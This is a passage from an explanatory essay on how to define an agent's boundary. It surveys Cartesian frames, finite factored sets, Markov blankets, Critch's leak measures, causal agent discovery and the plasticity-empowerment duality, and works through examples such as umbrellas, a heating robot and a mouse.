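In the umbrella frames, the agent never both controls and observes the same property, and this is true of every frame in which the environment has at least one option. To prove the general claim, suppose that some property S is both controllable and observable, and pick any environment option e.

1. S is preventable, so the agent has an option a₀ that leads outside S whatever the environment does. In particular, a₀ · e is outside S.
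2. S is ensurable, so the agent has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is inside S.
3. S is observable, so the agent has an option a that copies a₀ where S holds and a₁ where S fails.
4. If a · e is inside S, it must equal a₀ · e, which is outside S.
5. If a · e is outside S, it must equal a₁ · e, which is inside S.

Both cases are contradictions, so no such property exists. The impossible option a amounts to the instruction "carry an umbrella if and only if you are not carrying one".

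The proof needs only one column that contains worlds both inside and outside S. So if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, which means the environment alone determines whether S holds. But this condition isn't sufficient for S to be observable. In the blind frame, the environment alone determines whether it rains, but the agent can't respond to the rain.

The theorem allows ordinary feedback, in which a thermostat measures a room's temperature and then changes it, because the temperature at noon and the temperature at one o'clock are different properties. The thermostat can respond to the noon temperature and affect the later one. If it could also affect the noon temperature, it could use its measurement to make that measurement false. What an agent observes therefore has to be settled before what it controls, which gives frames a hint of "before" and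 "after" although their definition doesn't mention time.

### The bystander who observes everything

The definition of observation oddly implies that an agent with only one option observes every property of its world. If we put all four umbrella worlds in one row, the environment chooses both the umbrella and the weather, and the agent has a single option and controls nothing. The only pair of options to test is that option and itself, and the option trivially matches itself whether or not a given property holds.

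At the other extreme, the four worlds form a single column, so the agent chooses both the umbrella and the weather. It controls all 14 properties that hold in some of the worlds but not all, and it observes none of them. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this is counterintuitive for an all-powerful agent.

This happens because a frame has no sensors. A property is "observable" if the agent can condition its choices on it, which means that no conditional option is missing. A bystander has no choices to condition, so none of these options are missing. The same reasoning explains why the agent in the meteor frame "observes" a meteor that strikes before the agent exists.

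The definition therefore departs from the ordinary meaning of observation when an agent has very few options. An agent can even observe less after gaining an option. For example, an agent that can only carry an umbrella observes the rain by default. If it can also leave the umbrella at home, but can't see the weather, it is the agent of the blind frame and doesn't observe the rain. Measuring how much information reaches an agent requires a different quantity, such as the plasticity that Abel and colleagues pair with empowerment.

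### Moving the line

Since a boundary in this theory is a way of arranging worlds in a table, a modeller can move it by rearranging the table.

The simplest change is to swap the agent and the environment, which turns rows into columns. In the sighted frame, this makes the weather an agent with two options. The weather controls whether it rains, which the original agent observed. It observes nothing, because the original agent's use of the umbrella may depend on the rain. Abel and colleagues' definitions of agent and environment have the same symmetry.

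A modeller can also describe the worlds in less detail. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, a paper that presents part of the theory to philosophers, give the example of someone who may or may not ask for chocolate. The available snacks are oranges, apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If each world records which snack the person gets, all four columns differ. But suppose each world records only how much the person enjoys the snack, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns for apples and oranges are then duplicates, and after merging them the frame has two columns:

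| | Only fruit | Fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| Don't ask | 2 | 2 |

Merging worlds can change which options seem worth distinguishing. If the umbrella worlds differ only in whether the agent gets wet, the blind and sighted frames are identical once duplicate rows are removed, because always carrying an umbrella keeps the agent as dry as carrying one only in the rain.

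The level of detail also affects what an agent can observe, and so what counts as an input, because a more detailed description may record side effects of observing. Suppose that checking the weather makes the agent leave a minute late, and that the worlds record when it leaves. A conditional option then never leads to exactly the same world as choosing "umbrella" or "no umbrella" without checking, so rain isn't observable. If the modeller drops the departure time, rain is observable again.

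Four other operations leave the description of the worlds alone and change who chooses what:

| Operation | What it does | Example with the umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| Assume | Removes environment options | Assuming no meteor turns the meteor frame into the sighted frame |
| Commit | Removes agent options | Committing to ignore the weather turns the sighted frame into the blind frame |
| Externalize | Moves part of the agent's choice into the environment | Externalizing the umbrella in the blind frame leaves a bystander |
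| Internalize | Moves part of the environment's choice into the agent | Internalizing the weather in the blind frame makes the agent all-powerful |

Externalizing and internalizing don't always undo each other. Internalizing the weather in the blind frame lets the agent choose directly among all four worlds. If the weather is then externalized again, the environment decides between rain and sun, and the agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella in each case. The agent has two choices for rain and two for sun, which makes four options in total, and the result is the sighted frame.

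If we start with the sighted frame instead, the same two steps lead back to it, apart from duplicate rows. This gives a second definition of observation, in which a property is observable exactly when internalizing it and then externalizing it gives back the original frame. For the blind agent, the two steps produce a frame with two options that the agent never had. An engineer would have to add a sensor to a real machine for that frame to describe it.

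The operations also give a precise meaning to "subagent". In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, a corporation has a sales department, which has a personal assistant. Each can be an agent in its own frame, with the rest of the corporation in its environment. Someone who has made a commitment is also a subagent of the person they were before it, because they have fewer options in the same environment. The paper proves that a modeller can always get from an agent to any of its subagents by combining these two cases, first committing and then externalizing, although either step may change nothing.

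In the twin prisoner's dilemma, causal and functional decision theorists use different frames over the same four worlds, and two operations lead from the first frame to the second. In the causal decision theorist's frame, the agent is one body with two options, and its twin's move is part of the environment. Internalizing the twin's move gives a team that can choose any of the four outcomes. If the team then commits to outcomes where both moves match, two options remain, "both cooperate" and "both defect". The result is the functional decision theorist's frame, in which the agent is the program that both bodies run. The mathematics doesn't determine which frame an agent should use when it decides.

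### Getting time back

A frame can describe a multi-step process if its options are whole policies and its worlds are whole histories. Suppose Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef chooses the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third.

Yosef has eight options, because he has two choices for the first digit and four rules for choosing the third based on the second. Zoe also has four rules: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Zoe's digit isn't observable in Yosef's frame, because the definition requires that he be able to use it to choose both of his digits, and he can use it only for the third.

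To describe Yosef after his first move, we externalize the first digit, making it part of his environment, as a past action usually is. He can still choose what to write third after each of the four possible beginnings, which gives him 2⁴ = 16 options. Zoe's digit is now observable, but he no longer controls the first digit.

The same pattern holds in general. As a modeller externalizes more of an agent's history, the set of properties the agent controls can only shrink and the set it observes can only grow. The usual model of an agent assumes the order of observations and actions. Here, the modeller specifies which worlds agree up to each moment, and can then prove that the agent trades control for information over time.

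*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* compares this with Judea Pearl's work on causation, which showed how to infer causal diagrams from patterns of probability. The closer analogy is inferring the structure of a game from its payoff table. The table doesn't show who moves first or what each player knows at the time, but you can work out some of this from which combinations of strategies lead to the same result.

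### What a frame takes for granted

The theory derives inputs, outputs and time from a smaller set of assumptions, but one of them is that the agent can freely choose any of its options. Garrabrant and colleagues call this their most fundamental building block. One reader of the original posts asked where this freedom could come from, since earlier causes may determine what the agent does.

This isn't a serious problem for a modeller looking at a chess program from outside, who can work out the board position after each legal move even if the program is certain to make a particular one. It is more serious for an agent that can predict itself. The function · already supplies a result for every option, including those the agent will never take, so using a frame presupposes a solution to the problem of action counterfactuals. Uncertainty about logic is hard to add for a related reason. The set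 W may contain worlds that a long enough calculation would show to be impossible.

Rohin devoted an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* to the theory, which he thought was the first nice formal treatment of where to draw the line around an agent. The idea that an observable property must be entirely under the environment's control was new to him. But he warned readers not to expect a method for finding agents in a neural network. He wrote that the theory can't be applied directly to deterministic physical laws because it describes agency from the point of view of something that makes choices.

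His first example is deliberately unnatural. The atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, and the ice sheets in its environment either melt or don't. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if only one does, and cool if neither does. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it. The definitions all apply, but nobody should model the atmosphere as an agent. A frame describes what follows from treating something as an agent, but it isn't a reason to do so.

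Another reader pointed out a difficulty with using frames for fundamental physics. The microscopic laws take different states to different states, so in a complete physical description each pair of options would presumably lead to a different world. The table would then record little more than who chose what. Most of the interesting structure appears only after someone merges worlds into coarser ones, and the theory doesn't determine how to merge them.

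Frames also omit what the agent will do and how likely anything is. In a frame for the heating robot, each environment option has to specify whether the window is open, what the thermometer reads and whether each action would warm the room. In some options every action fails, and in others the room becomes warm even if the robot does nothing, so the robot can neither ensure nor prevent a warm room. This holds whether shutting the window and heating works 95% of the time or 5%. Garrabrant and colleagues list probabilities over the environment's options as future work, and note that these would make it possible to state that an agent maximizes expected utility. Without them, "controllable" is a worst-case notion, and most real agents control very little beyond their own behavior.

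These omissions matter less when comparing boundaries. Someone with two models of the same system, such as one where the agent is a language model alone and one where it also includes the runtime, can ask which properties the agent controls in each and which operations turn one into the other, without first settling on probabilities or goals. In his review, which appears with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Ben Pace values the theory for a similar reason. It gave him a formal way to think about having more or less agency, in terms of which facts about the world an agent can force to be true.

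### From frames to factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, no longer starts with an agent. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces it with a game of chess. One player's next move affects the outcome, and the opponent's guess about that move affects the opponent's own move, which in turn affects the move being guessed. The theory is meant to model such dependencies without treating "belief" or "agency" as basic concepts.

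A finite factored set is a finite set of worlds and a list of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers describes exactly one world. The blind frame is an example with two factors, "Is there an umbrella?" and "Is it raining?"

To compare two properties, a theorist finds the smallest set of factors that determines each one. If the two sets share no factors, the properties are "orthogonal", a kind of independence. If one set contains the other, the property with the smaller set comes first in time.

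The agent who sees the weather needs three factors: the weather, what the agent would do in the rain, and what it would do in the sun. There are now eight worlds, because each also specifies what the agent would have done in the other weather. The weather depends only on the first factor, while whether the agent carries an umbrella depends on all three, so the weather comes first. In the blind frame, the umbrella and the weather depend on different factors, so neither comes before the other.

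The order in time now depends on the list of factors rather than on an assumption about free choice, because none of the factors has to belong to an agent. The same eight worlds can be factored in other ways, and a different list can put the same two properties in a different order, so a theorist needs evidence about which factors are right.

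## Finding a boundary in a physical system

To build a Cartesian frame or list the factors of a factored set, someone first has to know which parts of the world to treat as separate. Suppose a physicist has a recording of every particle in the heating robot's room, with no labels for the robot, the thermometer or the window. The robot's particles obey the same laws as the air around it. Researchers have proposed several ways to find an agent's boundary from a system's dynamics, meaning how its parts affect one another over time.

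### Summaries that survive noise

The researcher John Wentworth starts from the idea that "agent" and "environment" make sense only in a zoomed-out description. Close up, a sensor and the air around it are atoms pushing on atoms, with no clean channel between them. A channel can appear at a distance because noise destroys detail. For example, if two stars are far apart, the churning plasma in one is approximately independent of the plasma in the other, given each star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass. Those few numbers summarise everything about one star that matters to the other.

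Wentworth applies this to a laptop running a short program, which sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3. The user sees "63" on the screen but not the machine code or the transistor voltages, because the noisy material between the user and the chip destroys that information. The laptop's output is the summary of the laptop that matters to things far away, and its input is the summary of those things that matters to the laptop. If the program is an agent, these summaries are its actions and observations. The abstraction leaks when someone outside can detect anything else about the running program. Hardware and compiler engineers try to keep such leaks small. "Far away" doesn't have to mean physical distance, since an engineer with a sensitive enough probe might read the voltages from across the room.

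In this account, an observation is a summary of the environment, not the data that reaches the agent. The heating robot's observation would be the state of the window, and the thermometer would be part of the noise in between. An agent can therefore be unsure what it has observed, which the usual model rules out.

Wentworth expects the boundary to be fuzzy on the input side. A person's incoming data could begin at the eye, the photoreceptors or the optic nerve. All three carry much the same information about distant objects, so they lead to about the same summary of the environment. The zoomed-out model contains that summary but has no variable for the incoming data, so it doesn't settle where the data enters the agent. On the output side, the model does have a variable for the action, which is whatever the agent assumes it controls when it plans. This gives a sharper criterion, although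 a driver may still count the car as part of themselves while driving.

The input line can be moved freely only past parts that lose little information. The robot's thermometer loses a lot, and moving the line past it changed the best possible score from 0.80 to 0.83.

The method's main weakness is that it finds a boundary around a star as readily as around a robot, so a modeller needs some other reason to call either one an agent. It also describes an action in two ways that can conflict, as a summary of what matters about the agent to the rest of the world and as what the agent chooses. In Soares's "Heating Up game", the heat from the agent's computing matters to the rest of the world, so it belongs in the summary, but the agent didn't choose it. A modeller can call the heat a leak instead, but only after deciding what the agent chooses.

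### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from another. If I is the state of the inside, E the state of the outside and B the state of the boundary, then B is a Markov blanket when

P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B).

Someone who knows B then learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Suppose the heating robot follows its best policy, shutting the window after "cold" and only heating after "not cold". The robot chooses to shut the window in 90% of the hours when the window is open and 30% of the hours when it is closed, so its choice is related to the state of the window. But anyone who knows the reading knows the choice, whatever the state of the window, so the reading is a Markov blanket between the window and the choice.

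The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others use Markov blankets to define where a living thing ends, as part of the theory behind active inference. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) describe this as one of the broadest accounts of the loop between perception and action. The account divides the blanket into sensory variables, which carry influence inward, and active variables, which carry it outward. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, by Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), uses blankets as a precise criterion for where a mind stops. In their view, blankets can be nested and extend beyond the body, so the stick in Bohr's example might be inside the mind's boundary.

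Jelle Bruineberg and his co-authors object that the free-energy literature treats Markov blankets as boundaries that exist in the world. Judea Pearl introduced the blankets in 1988 as a property of the variables in a model, and a model is a simplification that someone chose.

Whether the heating robot's reading is a blanket depends on the model, even if the robot and the room stay the same. Suppose that on freezing nights the tenant tends to keep the window closed and the robot's processor tends to make errors. In a model that includes these errors, the reading is no longer a blanket, because a closed window is evidence of a freezing night and therefore of errors. Adding the night's temperature to the blanket restores the separation.

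Markov blankets are also common. For example, if the future depends on the past only through the present, then the present is a Markov blanket between them, though no one considers it the boundary of an agent.

One reply to Bruineberg and his co-authors is to accept that the model determines the blanket, and ask when a model's blanket corresponds to a physical boundary. A cell membrane might qualify if the variables describe places and influence travels only between neighbouring places. Another response is to look for variables that the system itself uses. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, note that an observer can describe even a simple feedback device as reasoning with a model of its world, even though that model exists only in the observer's description. They therefore distinguish an observer's summaries from those that a system's own workings produce. In a cell's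 signalling network, for example, the rules by which molecules interact determine which molecular differences have any effect. An observer still has to discover which variables the system uses.

Demski made a different objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, but agents move and exchange matter with their surroundings. Suppose each variable describes one small region of space at one moment, and a grasshopper may hop left or right. Its skin will occupy different regions depending on which way it hops, so no fixed set of variables marks its boundary in both cases.

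Demski has since stopped endorsing this argument. One reply is to let the variables depend on the state of the world, so that one of them is "the state of the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is". Another is to define the blanket in a high-level causal model and specify how that model maps to the low-level physics, so that a change in one corresponds to a change in the other. Both replies allow a blanket to move. But a modeller has to find the grasshopper before defining a variable as "the grasshopper's skin, wherever it is", and can then use the blanket only to confirm that the skin separates the inside from the outside.

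### Measuring leaks in bits

Real boundaries are never perfect, so it helps to have a measure of how far one falls short. Andrew Critch proposes such a measure in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. He divides the complete state of the world into four parts:

- **E**, the environment.
- **P**, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls. It corresponds to perceptions.
- **A**, the active boundary, which the inside mainly controls. It corresponds to actions.
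- **V**, the "viscera", which is everything else inside.

If the boundary is perfect, influence from the environment reaches the viscera only through P, and influence from the viscera reaches the environment only through A. Critch calls inward leaks "infiltration" and outward leaks "exfiltration". With a prime for the next time step, they are

infiltration = I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E).

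I(X ; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that Y provides about X to someone who already knows Z. Infiltration therefore measures how much the environment helps predict the agent's next state, beyond what the agent's current state and perceptions already reveal. Critch then combines the values for all time steps, for example by averaging them.

Suppose an agent's memory is a single bit. At each step, with probability 0.1, stray interference overwrites it with a bit from the environment. That bit is independent of the memory and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half of the overwrites leave the memory unchanged, so someone who knows only the memory's current value expects it to change with probability 0.05. Their uncertainty about its next value is h(0.05), or about 0.286 bits, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p.

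Now suppose they also know the environment's bit. Half the time it matches the memory, and no change is possible. Otherwise the memory changes with probability 0.1, which leaves h(0.1), or about 0.469 bits of uncertainty. The leak is the difference:

h(0.05) − ½ × h(0.1) ≈ 0.286 − 0.234 ≈ 0.05 bits a step.

The leak is less than 0.1 bits because nothing in the memory shows which steps were overwrites. If the memory kept a record of them, the leak would be exactly 0.1 bits.

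A leak's size in bits can be a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose an anvil has a one-in-a-million chance of falling on the agent at each step. Whether it falls carries only about 0.00002 bits per step, far less than the memory leak, but a fall would destroy the agent.

The measure also depends on what normally happens in the environment. If the environment's bit were always 1, the same interference could still corrupt the memory, but the measured leak would be 0 because a bit that never varies provides no information. One critic made this point with patterns in a simulated world. A pattern seems to have a robust boundary because it would survive being hit by a bullet, but no record of a world without bullets can show this. The critic concluded that the definition should refer to interventions. An experimenter who replaced the environment's bit with coin tosses would detect the 0.05-bit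 leak.

Critch also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going. Some decision rule has to predict the system's next viscera and actions from its current viscera, actions and perceptions, and following the rule must not soon make it invalid. The rule can be a perfect description only if infiltration is zero. The requirement excludes systems that quickly fall apart, but a rock in a quiet field seems to meet it with the rule "stay as you are". Critch avoids the word "agent" here, partly because many living systems aren't very agentic.

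Some boundary crossings are harmless. For example, two paramecia may open their boundaries to exchange DNA, and Critch doesn't count this as a violation if each opens its boundary according to its own decision rule.

### Would it act differently if its actions worked differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world, so they look for agents by intervening on a system. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would probably change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

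Learning never changes a policy that covers every possible history, so "policy" needs a narrower meaning here. Kenton and colleagues consider a system that faces the same situation many times, and ask whether its rule for a single round changes in response to earlier rounds. An experimenter therefore has to make a lasting change and give the system time to respond.

To test a thermostat, the experimenter rewires the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning policy that no longer learns after training is generally not an agent, but the training process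 is. The heating robot fails the test if its table is fixed, but could pass if it kept re-estimating the table from experience.

The boundary this test finds can therefore extend into the past. Horibe and Suzuki describe *E. coli*, which turns down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of losing oxygen. When warming stops predicting oxygen loss, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. If a single bacterium can't make that adjustment, the agent is the bacterium together with its evolution.

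The test can also reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

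against 0.30 if it goes left. Moving the cheese mostly to the left would make left the better choice. So would making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that learns from repeated trials adapts to both changes.

The experimenter then makes the cheese appear regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse now has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If its choice had no effect on anything, the mouse would have no reason to respond to any of the changes. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms that label variables as decisions, goals or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under five assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally and that the experimenter can make any necessary change.

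One of the method's assumptions rules out separate agents that share a goal, so if a person and a robot assistant both want whatever the person wants, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

The results also depend on which variables the experimenter includes, which fits the argument by Abel, Barreto and colleagues that agency depends on a frame. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer's blueprint, the thermometer made from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. With all three variables, the method labels the blueprint as the decision and a correct reading as the goal. It labels the thermometer as the decision if the experimenter omits the blueprint, and as the goal if the experimenter omits the correct reading. Each answer is reasonable for its set of variables, but we learn little about the thermometer itself from its being labelled a decision.

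The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In a common type of reinforcement-learning system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts their rewards. A detailed model of the system contains two agents, and a coarser model contains one. In zac_kenton (2022), *Discovering Agents*, a summary of the work, the reply to a reader's question suggests that such coarsening may change the number of agents but should not change whether the system contains any agency, though this is still a conjecture.

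Ryan Carey objected in the same discussion that the method only works once someone has separated a system's policy from its other variables. He doubted that there is an objective answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant fights because something in it represents a desire to save its queen. He concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the method relies on this separation, but said that repeated rounds can supply it, because the policy is whatever stays fixed within a round and can change between rounds. He also replied that humans would have evolved different spinal reflexes in another kind of world, so a reflex is a result of evolution's adaptation, just as a thermostat is a result of its designers' choices. He hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt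 without being redesigned or evolving again.

### Influence in both directions

Measures of influence can also help to compare boundaries. Empowerment is how much an agent can affect its future observations. Plasticity, as Abel and colleagues define it in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, is how much its observations affect its actions. For a particular agent and environment, with actions first in each round,

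empowerment = Σᵢ I(a₁…aᵢ ; oᵢ | o₁…oᵢ₋₁)

plasticity = Σᵢ I(o₁…oᵢ₋₁ ; aᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁).

Each term in the first sum is the information that the agent's actions provide about the next observation, beyond what earlier observations reveal. The second sum measures the same thing in the other direction, from observations to actions. Researchers often define empowerment as the highest value any available policy could achieve, so it measures potential influence.

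The mirror result is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. This follows from the symmetry between agents and environments, since each one's actions are the other's observations. When Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. The more chips Alice has, the more bets she can make, so she is more empowered and Bob has more to respond to.

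The two quantities also limit each other, because their sum is the total information that the agent's actions and observations share, which can't exceed what either sequence can carry. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a switch. The switch has no effect on the light at one end of the corridor, and its influence increases from room to room until it controls the light completely at the other end.

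A one-bit version needs only a single room with a switch and a light. The agent tosses a coin to set the switch on or off. With probability c the light follows the switch, and otherwise it goes on or off at random. The agent then sees the light and sets the switch to match it.

| Probability c that the light follows the switch | Empowerment (bits) | Plasticity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
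| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The total is always 1 bit, because the agent's only observation is whether the light is on. When the switch controls the light completely, the agent learns nothing from the light that it didn't already know from its own action. The theorem that a Cartesian frame can't both control and observe the same property is related, but it has no intermediate cases. The limit applies only within a given period, so an agent can learn about its environment in one period and control it in another.

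Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both plasticity and empowerment above zero. Their mirror result implies that whenever a robot meets this condition, the room it interacts with does too. The criterion can exclude a machine that ignores its inputs, but it doesn't determine which side of the boundary is the agent.

Empowerment also counts only effects the agent can observe. Suppose the heating robot acts without a reading and takes its first one an hour later. Shutting the window and heating raises the probability of a warm room from 0.33 to 0.95, but it raises the probability of a "not cold" reading only from 0.58 to 0.64, because the heater doesn't affect the reading. The robot's choice can provide at most about 0.003 bits about the reading. By this measure the robot has almost no influence, even though its choice usually determines whether the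 room is warm.

Plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the agent's own actions fix everything it will observe. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead. Even a deterministic environment may look random to an agent with limited memory.

### Searching for a boundary and testing one

Both measures start from a given list of actions and observations, so they can be used to compare proposed boundaries but not to find one. Markov blankets, Critch's leaks and Wentworth's summaries could in principle be used in a search. A physicist could try every way of dividing the variables in the recording and keep the divisions with the smallest leaks. But even 20 variables can be sorted into Critch's four parts in 4²⁰, or about a trillion, ways. A real search would need shortcuts, such as considering only connected regions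 of space, and its results would still include objects like rocks and stars as well as robots.

Kenton and colleagues' method can then exclude the rocks. Given a list of variables and a way to intervene on them, it finds which ones are decisions without anyone labelling them first. The physicist has to be able to change how the heater works and see what the robot does, so a recording isn't enough. The number of experiments also grows quickly with the number of variables. The method's simplest version checks every ordered pair of variables while holding the rest fixed. Ten yes-or-no variables make 90 pairs, and each pair may need checking under 256 combinations of the other eight. More efficient procedures exist, but they rely on further assumptions.

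None of these proposals includes a demonstration on a physical system whose boundary was unknown. Wentworth's laptop has clear inputs and outputs because engineers designed it to. Critch defines infiltration and exfiltration but doesn't measure them in an organism. Abel and colleagues leave efficient ways to estimate plasticity and empowerment from data to future work. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples as diagrams, and claim that their process can identify agents "in principle and under some assumptions". They suggest running the experiments in software simulations, where they need few resources. Everitt considers practical algorithms almost beside the point, because he thinks the work's main value is in clarifying concepts.
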